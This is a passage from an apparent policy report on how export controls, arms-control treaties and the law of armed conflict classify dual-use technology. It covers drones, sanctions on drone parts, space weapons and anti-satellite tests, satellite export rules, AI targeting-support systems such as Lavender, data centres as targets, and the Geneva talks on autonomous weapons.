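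The January rule kept the thresholds but made it easier to export to friendly countries. Drones in the 30-to-60-minute band could go to most Wassenaar members without a licence. Some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers could go to a smaller group of allies under a licence exception, provided they could not carry 500 kg for 300 km. The bureau expected these changes to reduce licence applications by about 30 a year, which suggests that the controls were affecting few sales.

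A second rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), in force since 13 August, raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the gust figure. Drones with sensitive equipment, such as certain thermal cameras, stay under the stricter controls regardless of how long they can fly. Otherwise, as Steptoe points out, a buyer could purchase a cheap drone and remove its restricted camera.

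The same rule tightened controls on the least capable drones. The law firm WSGR explains that entry 9A012 now covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight, even if they previously fell below its technical thresholds. An American company that made a quadcopter like the Mavic could export it to most of the world without a licence, but before selling to China, Venezuela or any of four other countries, it would have to check that no military user or use was involved. The bureau has dropped much of its reliance on technical thresholds and now applies a military-use test to more drones.

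A design test still applies to military models. If a maker adds even one minor feature for a military customer that it would not include for civilian buyers, the bureau expects the maker to review the drone under a stricter entry for military aircraft. A clip for releasing grenades would prompt that review, but soldiers in Ukraine print such clips themselves and attach them after the drone arrives.

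### Ukraine: damage below every threshold

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging and destroying. The estimate is based on fieldwork with Ukrainian units. It includes purpose-built military drones, but a large share of the drones were quadcopters and FPVs made from civilian parts. It is still the best published figure for how far small drones had displaced other weapons.

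The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine reported that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in January 2025 than any other type of weapon. The monitors were particularly troubled by attacks on people in cars and buses, because the drone's operator usually has a live picture of the target.

The FPV drone is a worse aircraft than the Mavic by every figure in the table except payload. It costs a few hundred dollars, flies for a short time and usually makes one trip. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. FPVs are still effective because an army can afford to send several at one vehicle, and a charge of a kilogram or two can disable a tank if the pilot steers it into a weak spot.

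The thresholds measure what one aircraft can do, and no entry in either regime counts drones as a group. About 300 FPV drones can together carry as much explosive as one aircraft at the Category I payload, and Ukraine's government says the country's factories made more than two million drones in 2024. The thresholds also leave out accuracy and price, which determined how much damage each kilogram of explosive did and how many kilograms an army could send.

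The largest drones played a much smaller part in the war. Kuramitsu notes that the United States had not been selling or donating them to Kyiv, for fear that Russia would capture the technology. The missile regime's figures were a poor guide to which aircraft would matter at the front, though a reasonable one to which held secrets worth protecting.

### From aircraft to parts, buyers and uses

A government cannot usefully require a licence for every toy quadcopter, and a workshop can build first-person-view (FPV) drones from imported motors, batteries, cameras, radios and a small circuit board that keeps the aircraft level. Governments therefore began to regulate drone parts and their buyers.

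The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan maintain the common high-priority list, which covers 50 kinds of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. It starts with four classes of computer chip, followed by other electronics and items such as bearings and machine tools. Officials chose many of the entries after investigators took apart Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine and recorded the parts. The list therefore starts from a use test, and an ordinary chip is on it because somebody has already put chips like it into a weapon.

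The entries are customs codes with no performance figures. A code for processors covers chips from both washing machines and guidance systems, so a customs officer can apply it without an engineer. Such a broad control is workable against one country and the middlemen who supply it, but it would be unacceptable worldwide because it would cover much of the electronics trade. Exporters must look closely at new customers in places that resell to Russia, and since 2024 many EU exporters have had to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts.

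The results have been modest. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and an international group of sanctions experts calculated that Russia's imports of such battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their level before the full-scale invasion. Much of the trade had moved to sellers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey. The controls did raise prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that controlled goods sold from China to Russia became 87 per cent more expensive between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. At higher prices, a country can buy fewer drones with the same budget, though a country at war can increase its budget.

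China has more influence over this supply than all four of those governments, because its companies make most of the world's small drones and many of their parts. DJI suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept arriving through other countries. On 1 September 2023 China began to require export licences for some more capable drones and for parts such as some engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment. A year later it revised the technical criteria for these controls and lifted a temporary control on some consumer drones.

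The Chinese rules also have a catch-all clause that bans the export of any civilian drone, even an unlisted one, for military purposes, terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. On paper this is the broadest drone control discussed here, because it covers even a hand-carried consumer drone such as a Mavic if the exporter knows that the buyer is a soldier.

In practice the clause's effect depends on what the exporter knows and which cases Chinese officials pursue. A trading company can write "aerial photography" on a form, and large numbers of Chinese drones and parts have continued to reach both armies. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavics to Ukraine but was still selling them to Russia. China's government says it strictly controls dual-use goods and has not supplied lethal weapons to either side. Trade records rarely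 identify the final user, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the dispute. But a rule that depends on purpose makes it easy for whoever enforces it to favour one customer over another.

Both armies have also changed their drones faster than officials can update control lists. When jamming began to cut the radio link between pilots and their drones, builders replaced it with optical fibre, much like the kind used in telephone networks, which unwinds from a spool behind the aircraft. Other builders added software that keeps the drone on target for the last few hundred metres, a step towards the autonomous weapons that governments are discussing at the UN. Ukrainian manufacturers, facing shortages and higher prices for Chinese parts, began making more of their own motors, frames and circuit boards, which foreign export controls cannot restrict.

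## Space: from defining the weapon to judging conduct

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, bars states from putting into orbit any object carrying nuclear weapons or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". The rule for the Moon and other celestial bodies is stricter. According to the US State Department's account of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, nobody may build military bases, hold manoeuvres or test weapons of any kind there.

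Article IV does not ban other weapons in orbit, including lasers, jammers and ordinary explosives. The treaty also allows a ballistic missile to carry a nuclear warhead through space on its way to a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. Some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space, but the leading military powers have not behaved as if they agreed.

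In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States "has on-orbit space control weapons", the first such admission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). He did not say whether the weapons physically destroy satellites or interfere with them in some other way. In December the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) describes the Chinese action as a test for missile defence. Either country would have broken Article IV only if its weapon was one of mass destruction. In 2024 US officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which would break Article IV if Russia put it into orbit. Russia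 denied the accusation, and that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty.

### Why nobody has agreed what a space weapon is

In February 2020 an American servicing craft called MEV-1 docked with an ageing communications satellite and took over its steering, which kept it in service for another five years. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite, SJ-21, took hold of a dead navigation satellite and towed it away from the busy orbit where it had been drifting. Both jobs were useful, but a craft that can do either can also drag a working satellite out of position or snap off its antenna. Repair and attack require the same cameras, fuel and grip, so a craft's design gives very little basis for classifying it as a weapon.

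American and Soviet negotiators ran into this problem in 1978 and 1979, when they discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons. The New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* recounts that technical definitions held up the talks, and that Moscow insisted on including the US space shuttle. The shuttle was a civilian vehicle, but it would have a large cargo bay and a robot arm for handling satellites.

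Defining a space weapon by its location is also difficult, because a missile launched from the ground can hit a satellite without ever being stationed in space. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites this way in 2007, and the United States, India and Russia have also shot down satellites of their own. The American missile, fired from a ship in 2008, was a modified missile-defence interceptor.

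According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), missile defence and anti-satellite missiles need the same rocket motors, guidance and control systems. A satellite can be the easier target because it follows a predictable path and doesn't release decoys. As a rule of thumb, a missile can lift a payload to an altitude of about half its range, so an interceptor with a range of 2,000 km could reach a satellite at about 1,000 km. A definition that covered every missile able to hit a satellite would therefore cover much of missile defence. Excluding those missiles would leave out a weapon that four countries have already demonstrated.

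### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China nevertheless proposed a definition in a draft treaty, which they submitted in February 2008 to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Their ambassadors presented a revised text six years later (Borodavkin and Wu, 2014, *Letter dated 10 June 2014*).

The revised draft defines a weapon in outer space as any space object "produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning" of other objects in space, on the ground or in the air. The definition also covers objects meant to kill people or to inflict damage "by using any principles of physics". An object counts as placed in space if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently. Members would promise not to place weapons in space or to use or threaten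 force against each other's space objects.

This is a design test, and it works for an object with only one purpose. An interceptor in orbit is a weapon, and so is a jammer, because the definition covers disruption. SJ-21 is not a weapon if its maker built it to tow dead satellites. It could become one if converted, but the draft does not settle whether new software, or just a new order from the ground, would count as conversion. A ground-launched missile that strikes a satellite on its way up falls outside the definition because it never meets the conditions for placement.

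The promise not to use force partly fills this gap because it would apply to the tug or the missile once somebody attacked with it, but by then the satellite may be lost. The draft also preserves the right of self-defence, which an attacker would probably claim.

The American ambassador, Rocca (2008), in *Letter dated 19 August 2008*, had set out the US objections to the first version in detail. The revision answered some of them:

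| US objection in 2008 | What the 2014 draft did |
|---|---|
| States could still build, test and deploy ground-based anti-satellite weapons | Left this unchanged |
| The draft had no binding system of verification | Still left verification to a possible later protocol |
| China's 2007 test against its own satellite would arguably have been legal | Limited "use of force" to other states' objects, which makes such a test more clearly legal |
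| A new organisation could take unspecified "steps to put an end to the violation" | Let the organisation find a violation, recommend remedies and refer disputes to the UN |
| A simple majority could amend the treaty | Required consensus for amendments |

Russia and China had made concessions on procedure but kept the scope they wanted. Gandenberger (2014) reported in *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* that the American official Frank Rose responded that the new text did not address the "significant flaws" of the old one.

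China replied in 2015 that the treaty was aimed at actions rather than weapons and could be effective without inspections, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears from the Chairman-Designate of the First Committee* (2015). China said a protocol on inspections could come later. The United States said it could not support leaving verification to later protocols. In slides defending the draft, Liu of the Chinese foreign ministry cited the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that a treaty can work without verification.

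The biological treaty is an unfortunate precedent, because the Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme under it. The argument about actions is also only half right. Placing an object in orbit is an action, but nobody can tell whether the draft forbids it without first deciding whether the object is a weapon. Inspectors could look inside a satellite before launch if its owner agreed. A photograph taken in orbit might show a robot arm, but not what the owner intends to do with it.

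Better verification might not have changed the American position. Rocca wrote that the United States had long considered any further limits on space-based systems contrary to its national security interests. The draft would have banned interceptors in orbit, which American missile-defence planners wanted to keep as an option, but not the kind of missile that China had fired the year before.

### From the object to the act

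According to UN Geneva (2018), an American official told the Conference on Disarmament in August 2018 that the fundamental question was how to discern the intentions behind a country's actions in space. In December 2020 Britain led an attempt to avoid that question through a UN General Assembly resolution, which asked governments which kinds of behaviour in space they considered responsible and which they found threatening. Governments could reply without agreeing on what a weapon was. A working group took up the subject in 2022 and 2023 but ended without an agreed report.

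The clearest rule to come out of this approach began in April 2022, when the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth's surface or the air. Nearly forty countries have made the same pledge, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and the members of the European Union. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling on all states to refrain from such tests. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Those three and the United States are the only countries that have carried out these tests, and only the United States has pledged to stop. The US pledge is fairly easy to withdraw because, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (2026) points out, it has never become a US statute.

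The pledge is unusually easy to check, because early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a launch and radars around the world can count the fragments. When Russia destroyed an old satellite in November 2021, trackers found more than 1,500 pieces, and nobody had to examine the missile or guess what Russia intended. The pledge also addresses a harm that affects every country with satellites. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their spacecraft. More than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimetre already orbit the Earth.

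Under the pledge, a country can still build and deploy the same missile, and practise by aiming it at an empty point in space. The pledge covers tests but not wartime attacks, which fall under the law of armed conflict, including its rules on when a commercial satellite becomes a lawful target. It also doesn't cover lasers, jammers, computer attacks or weapons already in orbit. The United States probably gives up less by making the pledge than a country that had never tried its missile on a satellite would.

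Close approaches are harder to regulate. An American general said in March 2025 that Chinese satellites were "practicing dogfighting" in low orbit. Tracking data can show how close two satellites came, but rehearsing an attack may look much like rehearsing a repair. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggested that states give notice of close approaches where possible and commit to refrain from "non-consensual and uncoordinated" ones.

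Consent is a better test than intention because the owner of the approached satellite knows whether it agreed. The export rules for hacking tools use a similar condition, but violations are easier to detect in space, since other countries can often see a satellite moving and a break-in can go unnoticed for months. The rule would also restrict the United States, which uses its own satellites to inspect other countries' spacecraft. And a government may not want to complain about an approach to a satellite whose purpose is secret.

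Judging conduct also requires monitoring it. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying compliance constructs to constrain counterspace capabilities* (2024) argues that each party to an agreement must be able to verify compliance without relying on others, and finds a worldwide shortage of the necessary sensors and expertise. If the United States can verify a rule on its own but a smaller country cannot, the smaller country may see the rule as a request to trust American data.

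Governments at the UN talks have not settled whether to pursue rules on conduct or a treaty on weapons. The General Assembly set up a separate working group for each approach, then replaced both with a single group that meets twice a year until 2028, according to UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*. Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) describes how the first session, in April 2025, stalled over the old disputes. The second, in July 2025, adopted an agenda and a timetable. The Federation of American Scientists found the July 2026 session relatively constructive, though governments still disagreed about which capabilities to regulate, how to verify the rules and where to begin. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), summarising a report by Breaking Defense, judged in December that the second year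 had produced "arguably very little".

Rules on conduct also depend on knowing who owns which satellites. In *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, Gohd (2026) reported that Russia's decision violates an agreement about 50 years old. Other countries will still see the satellites, but Russia will no longer officially state which ones are its own and what general function they serve.

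### When every satellite was a munition

From March 1999 to November 2014, American export law took a much simpler approach and kept all satellites and their specially designed parts on the US Munitions List, including satellites that carried only television channels. This period is an imperfect natural experiment in over-classification.

In 1995 and 1996, two Chinese rockets failed while carrying satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral. Engineers from both companies helped investigate, and a congressional committee concluded that their advice could also help China build more reliable missiles. Both cases later ended in multimillion-dollar settlements. In 1998 Congress responded to the cases by ordering all commercial satellites moved from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the munitions list. Because a statute required the listing, officials could not remove a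 satellite even if they thought it harmless.

The committee was concerned about advice on rockets, but the remedy applied to satellites sent to any country. An American manufacturer needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with a customer in Canada or an insurer in London. The owner of a European satellite also needed US permission to send it abroad for launch if it contained a single American component from the munitions list. Owners could not get permission for launches in China, so a French-led manufacturer began to sell satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning they had no parts covered by the American munitions rules. A Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. Some of these satellites turned out to contain controlled American parts, and the manufacturer dropped the product line.

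American companies lost market share in the same years. According to a figure the aerospace industry often quoted, the US share of satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade body, counted manufacturing revenue and found a smaller fall, from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to a little over 40 per cent in the mid-2000s.

The listing can't explain all of this. American companies dominated the market in 1995 even though many of the more capable communications satellites were still on the munitions list. President Clinton moved the last of them to the Commerce Department in 1996. The late 1990s were also exceptionally good years because American factories were building dozens of satellites for two telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, which both soon went bankrupt. Demand then fell with the telecommunications crash,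 and European manufacturers had become stronger competitors. With only a few large orders a year, a handful of contracts could also change market shares a great deal.

Companies' estimates suggest a smaller loss. In a survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, published in 2007, they estimated that export controls lost them roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales, about 1 per cent of the industry's revenue. That percentage is low partly because the US government was the industry's main customer. Small parts suppliers, who depended more on foreign buyers and had fewer lawyers, suffered more. The companies had a reason to blame regulation, so even this estimate may be high. The listing probably hurt parts makers and sales to buyers who wanted a Chinese launch, but it probably explains less of the fall in overall market share than the industry claimed.

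The benefit to security is at least as hard to measure. The rules kept most Western satellites off Chinese rockets for years, so China lost launch business and contact with Western engineers. China went on to build and sell its own communications satellites, launching one for Nigeria in 2007 and one for Venezuela in 2008.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely be removed from the munitions list. In January 2013 Congress returned the decision to the president but kept the ban on exports to China. The new rules took effect in 2014. It is hard to tell whether loosening the controls reversed the effects of tightening them, because the market has changed too much. SpaceX, the largest American satellite maker, now builds thousands of satellites for its own network and exports hardly any.

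### What replaced the blanket category

The 2014 rules put ordinary communications satellites on the Commerce Department's list and kept others on the munitions list based on their function or performance. Satellites that gather signals intelligence or attack other spacecraft remained munitions. For satellites that photograph the Earth, officials chose a parameter test based on the width of the telescope's opening, called its aperture. They set the limit at 0.35 m in 2014 and raised it to 0.50 m in 2017.

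Aperture matters because light spreads out slightly as it passes through an opening. The smallest detail a telescope can separate on the ground is approximately:

detail = 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ aperture

For a satellite 500 km up observing in green light (a wavelength of 550 nanometres), the old limit corresponds to a detail of about 0.96 m and the new one to about 0.67 m. An analyst could more easily tell a lorry from a missile launcher with a telescope at the new limit.

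For optical satellites, the rules limit the aperture, which stays the same at any altitude and which an exporter can measure before the sale. The sharpness of the pictures is closer to what an army cares about, but it changes with altitude. The same satellite would see details half as large at 250 km as at 500 km. For radar satellites, which don't need daylight, the rules use bandwidth, the spread of radio frequencies in each pulse. A wider spread gives finer detail, and at 300 MHz, one of the limits, the theoretical resolution is about half a metre.

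Since 2017 the Commerce list has also covered craft such as MEV-1 that service other spacecraft, while craft built to attack other spacecraft remain on the munitions list. Diplomats have failed for decades to agree on a similar distinction. It is easier to make in export law, where officials can license a repair craft for one buyer and refuse it to another, than in a treaty, which must either ban the craft or allow it.

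### Rockets and missiles

The 2014 reform left the rockets that carry satellites on the munitions list, in the same category as ballistic missiles. The missile regime's range and payload figures apply to both.

Long-range missiles and space launchers have been alike since the start of the space age. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a Soviet intercontinental missile with a satellite in place of the warhead. Decades later, a company sold commercial launches on retired Soviet SS-18 missiles. A long-range missile must reach about 7 km a second, and a rocket putting a satellite into low orbit about 7.8, so both need powerful engines, stages that separate cleanly and precise guidance.

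Unlike a satellite, a warhead needs a heat shield to survive its return through the atmosphere. Armies prefer propellants that can stay in a missile for years, while many space rockets use liquid oxygen, which crews load shortly before launch. These differences make some space rockets poor weapons, but a country can still learn a great deal about engines and staging by launching them.

The UN Security Council has tried two ways of dealing with this. Since 2009 it has forbidden North Korea to conduct any launch using ballistic missile technology, which rules out satellite launches whatever their purpose. For Iran, a 2010 resolution covered missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". The resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal replaced this capability test with a design test, calling on Iran to avoid activity with missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons.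 For years, Iran argued that the request did not apply because it had designed its missiles and satellite launchers for other purposes, while Western governments pointed to what the rockets could do. The United States and European governments hold that the 2010 wording came back into force in September 2025, which Iran, Russia and China dispute.

Agreements that only require notice of a launch can avoid distinguishing missiles from space rockets. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, asks members to announce launches of both. Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009. It defines a ballistic missile partly by its use to deliver a weapon, but it also covers space rockets, so radar operators have some warning of either kind of launch.

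## The law of armed conflict: civilian objects that become military by use

The law of armed conflict has separate rules for acquiring weapons and for choosing targets. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state acquiring a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", such as targeting software, to determine whether it would be lawful to use. Article 52(2) of the same treaty sets out when an object, such as the building where an enemy runs that software, is a lawful target. Something can fall under one article and not the other. For example, a data centre full of ordinary servers may become a target although nobody would call it a weapon.

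### What a state has to review

Article 36, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, requires a state to review any new weapon it studies or develops, and the duty also covers "acquisition or adoption". An army therefore can't avoid a review by buying a finished product from a civilian supplier. The supplier has no duty under the article. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some commentators want states to review whatever private companies develop with state sponsorship or make for export.

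The treaty does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". The ICRC reads "methods and means" as weapons in the widest sense and the way forces use them. States have written narrower definitions for their own lawyers. An Australian defence instruction from 2005 covers instruments of combat used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten, and expressly includes targeting devices. A US Air Force instruction from 2011 covers devices designed to kill, injure or disable people or to destroy or damage property, and excludes launch platforms such as aircraft. A program that picks targets fits the Australian definition more easily than the American one.

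Under the Air Force instruction's separate rules for cyber tools, software meant to disrupt or destroy an enemy's computer systems needs a legal review, but software meant solely to get into a system and collect data does not. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, makes a similar distinction. It counts software as a means of warfare if somebody uses, designs or intends it for a cyber attack, which it defines as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. A program that only steals the enemy's plans doesn't meet that definition, but it would if somebody added a module for wrecking generators.

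The Tallinn experts also thought that an attacker must control a thing before it can count as the attacker's means of warfare, so the internet does not count just because malicious code travels over it. On that reasoning, a hosted AI model that an army uses through a commercial account is a doubtful case, because the provider can close the account.

Reviewers look at a weapon's normal or expected use, according to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn. This is manageable for a rifle, but the expected uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended, so lawyers can review only the particular uses the army has in mind.

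Weapons reviews also depend on the system staying the same. Reinhold and colleagues discuss software that keeps learning after deployment, so laboratory tests may not predict how it will behave in battle. One suggestion is to monitor it continuously or review it again at intervals. They consider it arguable that states should forbid such learning altogether in weapons that identify and engage targets on their own. A hosted model raises much the same problem whenever its provider replaces it with a new version.

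Weapon reviews receive almost no outside supervision. According to Reinhold and colleagues, the prevailing view is that Article 36 does not bind states outside the protocol, including the United States, Israel, India and Turkey. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. In Britain, serving military lawyers conduct the reviews, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The process adopted by the UK for conducting 'weapon reviews'* (2016). Governments rarely publish the results. In *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) relied on a questionnaire to describe how nine countries conduct their reviews.

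### Software that recommends targets

An AI decision-support system analyzes surveillance data and proposes targets, and an officer decides what to attack. Israel has used one such system, the Gospel, to preselect targets in Gaza. Speed is part of the appeal. According to Reinhold and colleagues, a US research project called Convergence aimed to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

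The Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cites reports linking American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians.

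Whether a state must review such a decision-support system under Article 36 is disputed. Klonowska's 2020 article, as summarised by Reinhold and colleagues, favours review when the system is integral to military decision-making and makes humanitarian law harder to apply. Meier, by contrast, holds that a state must review decision-support systems only if it has explicitly extended its reviews to them.

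Meier's position fits ordinary usage. Binoculars, maps and spreadsheets also shape attacks, and no army reviews a spreadsheet as a weapon. A recommendation injures nobody until a person acts on it, and that person already has a duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify the target. But the comparison with binoculars weakens as the officer exercises less judgment. If staff approve nearly every name in 20 seconds, the system has in effect chosen the targets, and a flaw in it will recur across thousands of strikes, as a faulty fuse would.

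The better argument for review probably rests on the word "method". Whether or not the software is a weapon, a standing procedure of striking people above a certain score after a 20-second check is a way of conducting attacks, and the ICRC reads Article 36 as covering ways of using weapons. Lawyers could then test the procedure, including its error rate and the time allowed for checking, before anybody relied on it. The same approach would work for a general-purpose model that analysts use to summarise intercepted calls, because lawyers would have to decide only whether the army's intended use is lawful, not whether the model is a weapon.

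In 2023 the United States issued a non-binding political declaration that calls for legal reviews of military AI capabilities, not only of weapons. States that endorse it pledge to follow it, but outsiders cannot verify that they do.

### When an object becomes a lawful target

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective, and so open to attack, only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

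The four ways an object can make an effective contribution resemble some of the tests in other weapons law. "Nature" is close to a design test and covers tanks, warships and military radars. "Location" covers a mountain pass or a bridge that troops need. "Purpose" here means intended future use, and covers a cruise ship that a navy is about to turn into a troop carrier. "Use" means current use, and can cover almost any object.

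A civilian object that becomes a military objective through its use can also lose that status when the use ends. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. An attacker who strikes the bus after it returns to civilian use has hit a protected object, even if it was a lawful target earlier that day.

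An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and, where feasible, choose the less harmful of the available means. Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is still civilian.

### A satellite network and a data centre

Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service, throughout the war. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told the UN that such "quasi-civilian" infrastructure could become a legitimate target for retaliation. That is too broad a claim about a whole class of satellites, because Article 52(2) applies to particular objects at a particular time. The table has two invented examples, a network of thousands of satellites that carries both military and civilian traffic and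 a data centre that serves hospitals and an army.

| Question | Satellite network | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contribute effectively to military action? | Yes, for the satellites, ground stations and terminals that carry the army's traffic | Yes, if the army's programs run there |
| Would an attack bring a definite advantage now? | Little from destroying one satellite if others replace it within minutes; more from jamming terminals near the front | A good deal if the army has no other copy; little if its programs restart elsewhere |
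| What harm to civilians counts? | Lost connections, possibly in other countries, and debris | Deaths among staff, and hospitals that lose patient records or the systems they need for treatment |
| Is there a less harmful way? | Jamming a limited area | Disabling only the army's servers or accounts |

The advantage condition is harder to meet for part of a satellite network or cloud service than for a bridge, because engineers design these systems so that losing any one part makes little difference. The better that design works, the weaker the legal case for destroying a single part. An attacker might instead treat the whole network as the target, but would then have to weigh the civilian harm from losing all of it against the military advantage.

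Attacking a network that both armed forces and civilians use can harm civilians far from the battlefield. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

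Lawyers disagree about how much of the data centre becomes a military objective. If the army's servers stand in a separate hall with their own power supply, an attacker can plausibly treat that hall alone as the objective. If the army rents capacity on machines that also hold hospital records, its share cannot be separated in this way, and most lawyers would treat the whole facility as a military objective and count the loss to the hospitals as civilian harm. The building does not get a hospital's special protection, but the Tallinn experts extended that protection to computers and data that form an integral part of a medical unit's work.

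Most of those experts did not think that data in general count as an "object", which would leave other civilian records with less protection than the same records on paper. In July 2026 the ICRC asked states to give particular attention to civilian data and critical digital infrastructure, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

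In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third facility in Bahrain, according to Amazon. Banks and payment companies were among the customers that reported disruption. Iranian media linked the Bahrain attack to such centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. Such a general claim does not meet Article 52(2). The attacker would need information that these particular buildings were contributing to military action, and that damaging them would bring a definite advantage even though the army's programs might move to another region.

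The United States has long treated objects that sustain a country's capacity to wage war, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds the fighting, as military objectives, so it is badly placed to object if others read the article this broadly. Most other states and the ICRC reject this reading. Applied to computing, it could make a data centre a lawful target because it brings in a large share of a government's revenue, even if it serves no soldiers.

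A use test of this kind depends on specific acts, so it can classify the same bus differently at nine o'clock and at noon, which no control list could do. It does not affect the hospital's servers until an army starts using the same building. But it provides no control before the military use begins. Article 52 does not forbid a company to sell computing to an army or require anyone to ask permission. It changes only what the enemy may do to the building afterwards, and other customers then bear part of the harm. Article 58 comes closest to prevention, since it requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. An army that rents a separate facility would comply with it.

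### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Since 2014, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries, to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. On 4 September 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a future instrument. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and some other technology, "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

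That description does not mention AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, can choose a target without machine learning, while a missile may use AI to steady its camera even though a soldier picks every target. The concern is who chooses the target. The ICRC (2026) explains that, once activated, a weapon that chooses its own targets strikes when its surroundings match a general target profile, so its user does not know in advance exactly who or what it will hit. A description based on a particular technique would also go out of date. Nigeria praised the text as "technologically neutral", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

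In this report's terms, paragraph 25 is a capability test. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said on the record that the description does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, according to another United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals to use each criterion but did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a weapon from the description by calling it a surveillance drone.

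The chair's statement also explained how specific a human choice must be to keep a system outside the description. The description appears not to cover a system that attacks a group of targets the attack's planners have themselves picked out, such as one particular formation. It does cover a system that is given only a class of targets, such as any tank in a valley, and determines which objects to attack. It would therefore not cover the software in Ukraine that holds a drone on a vehicle its pilot has chosen.

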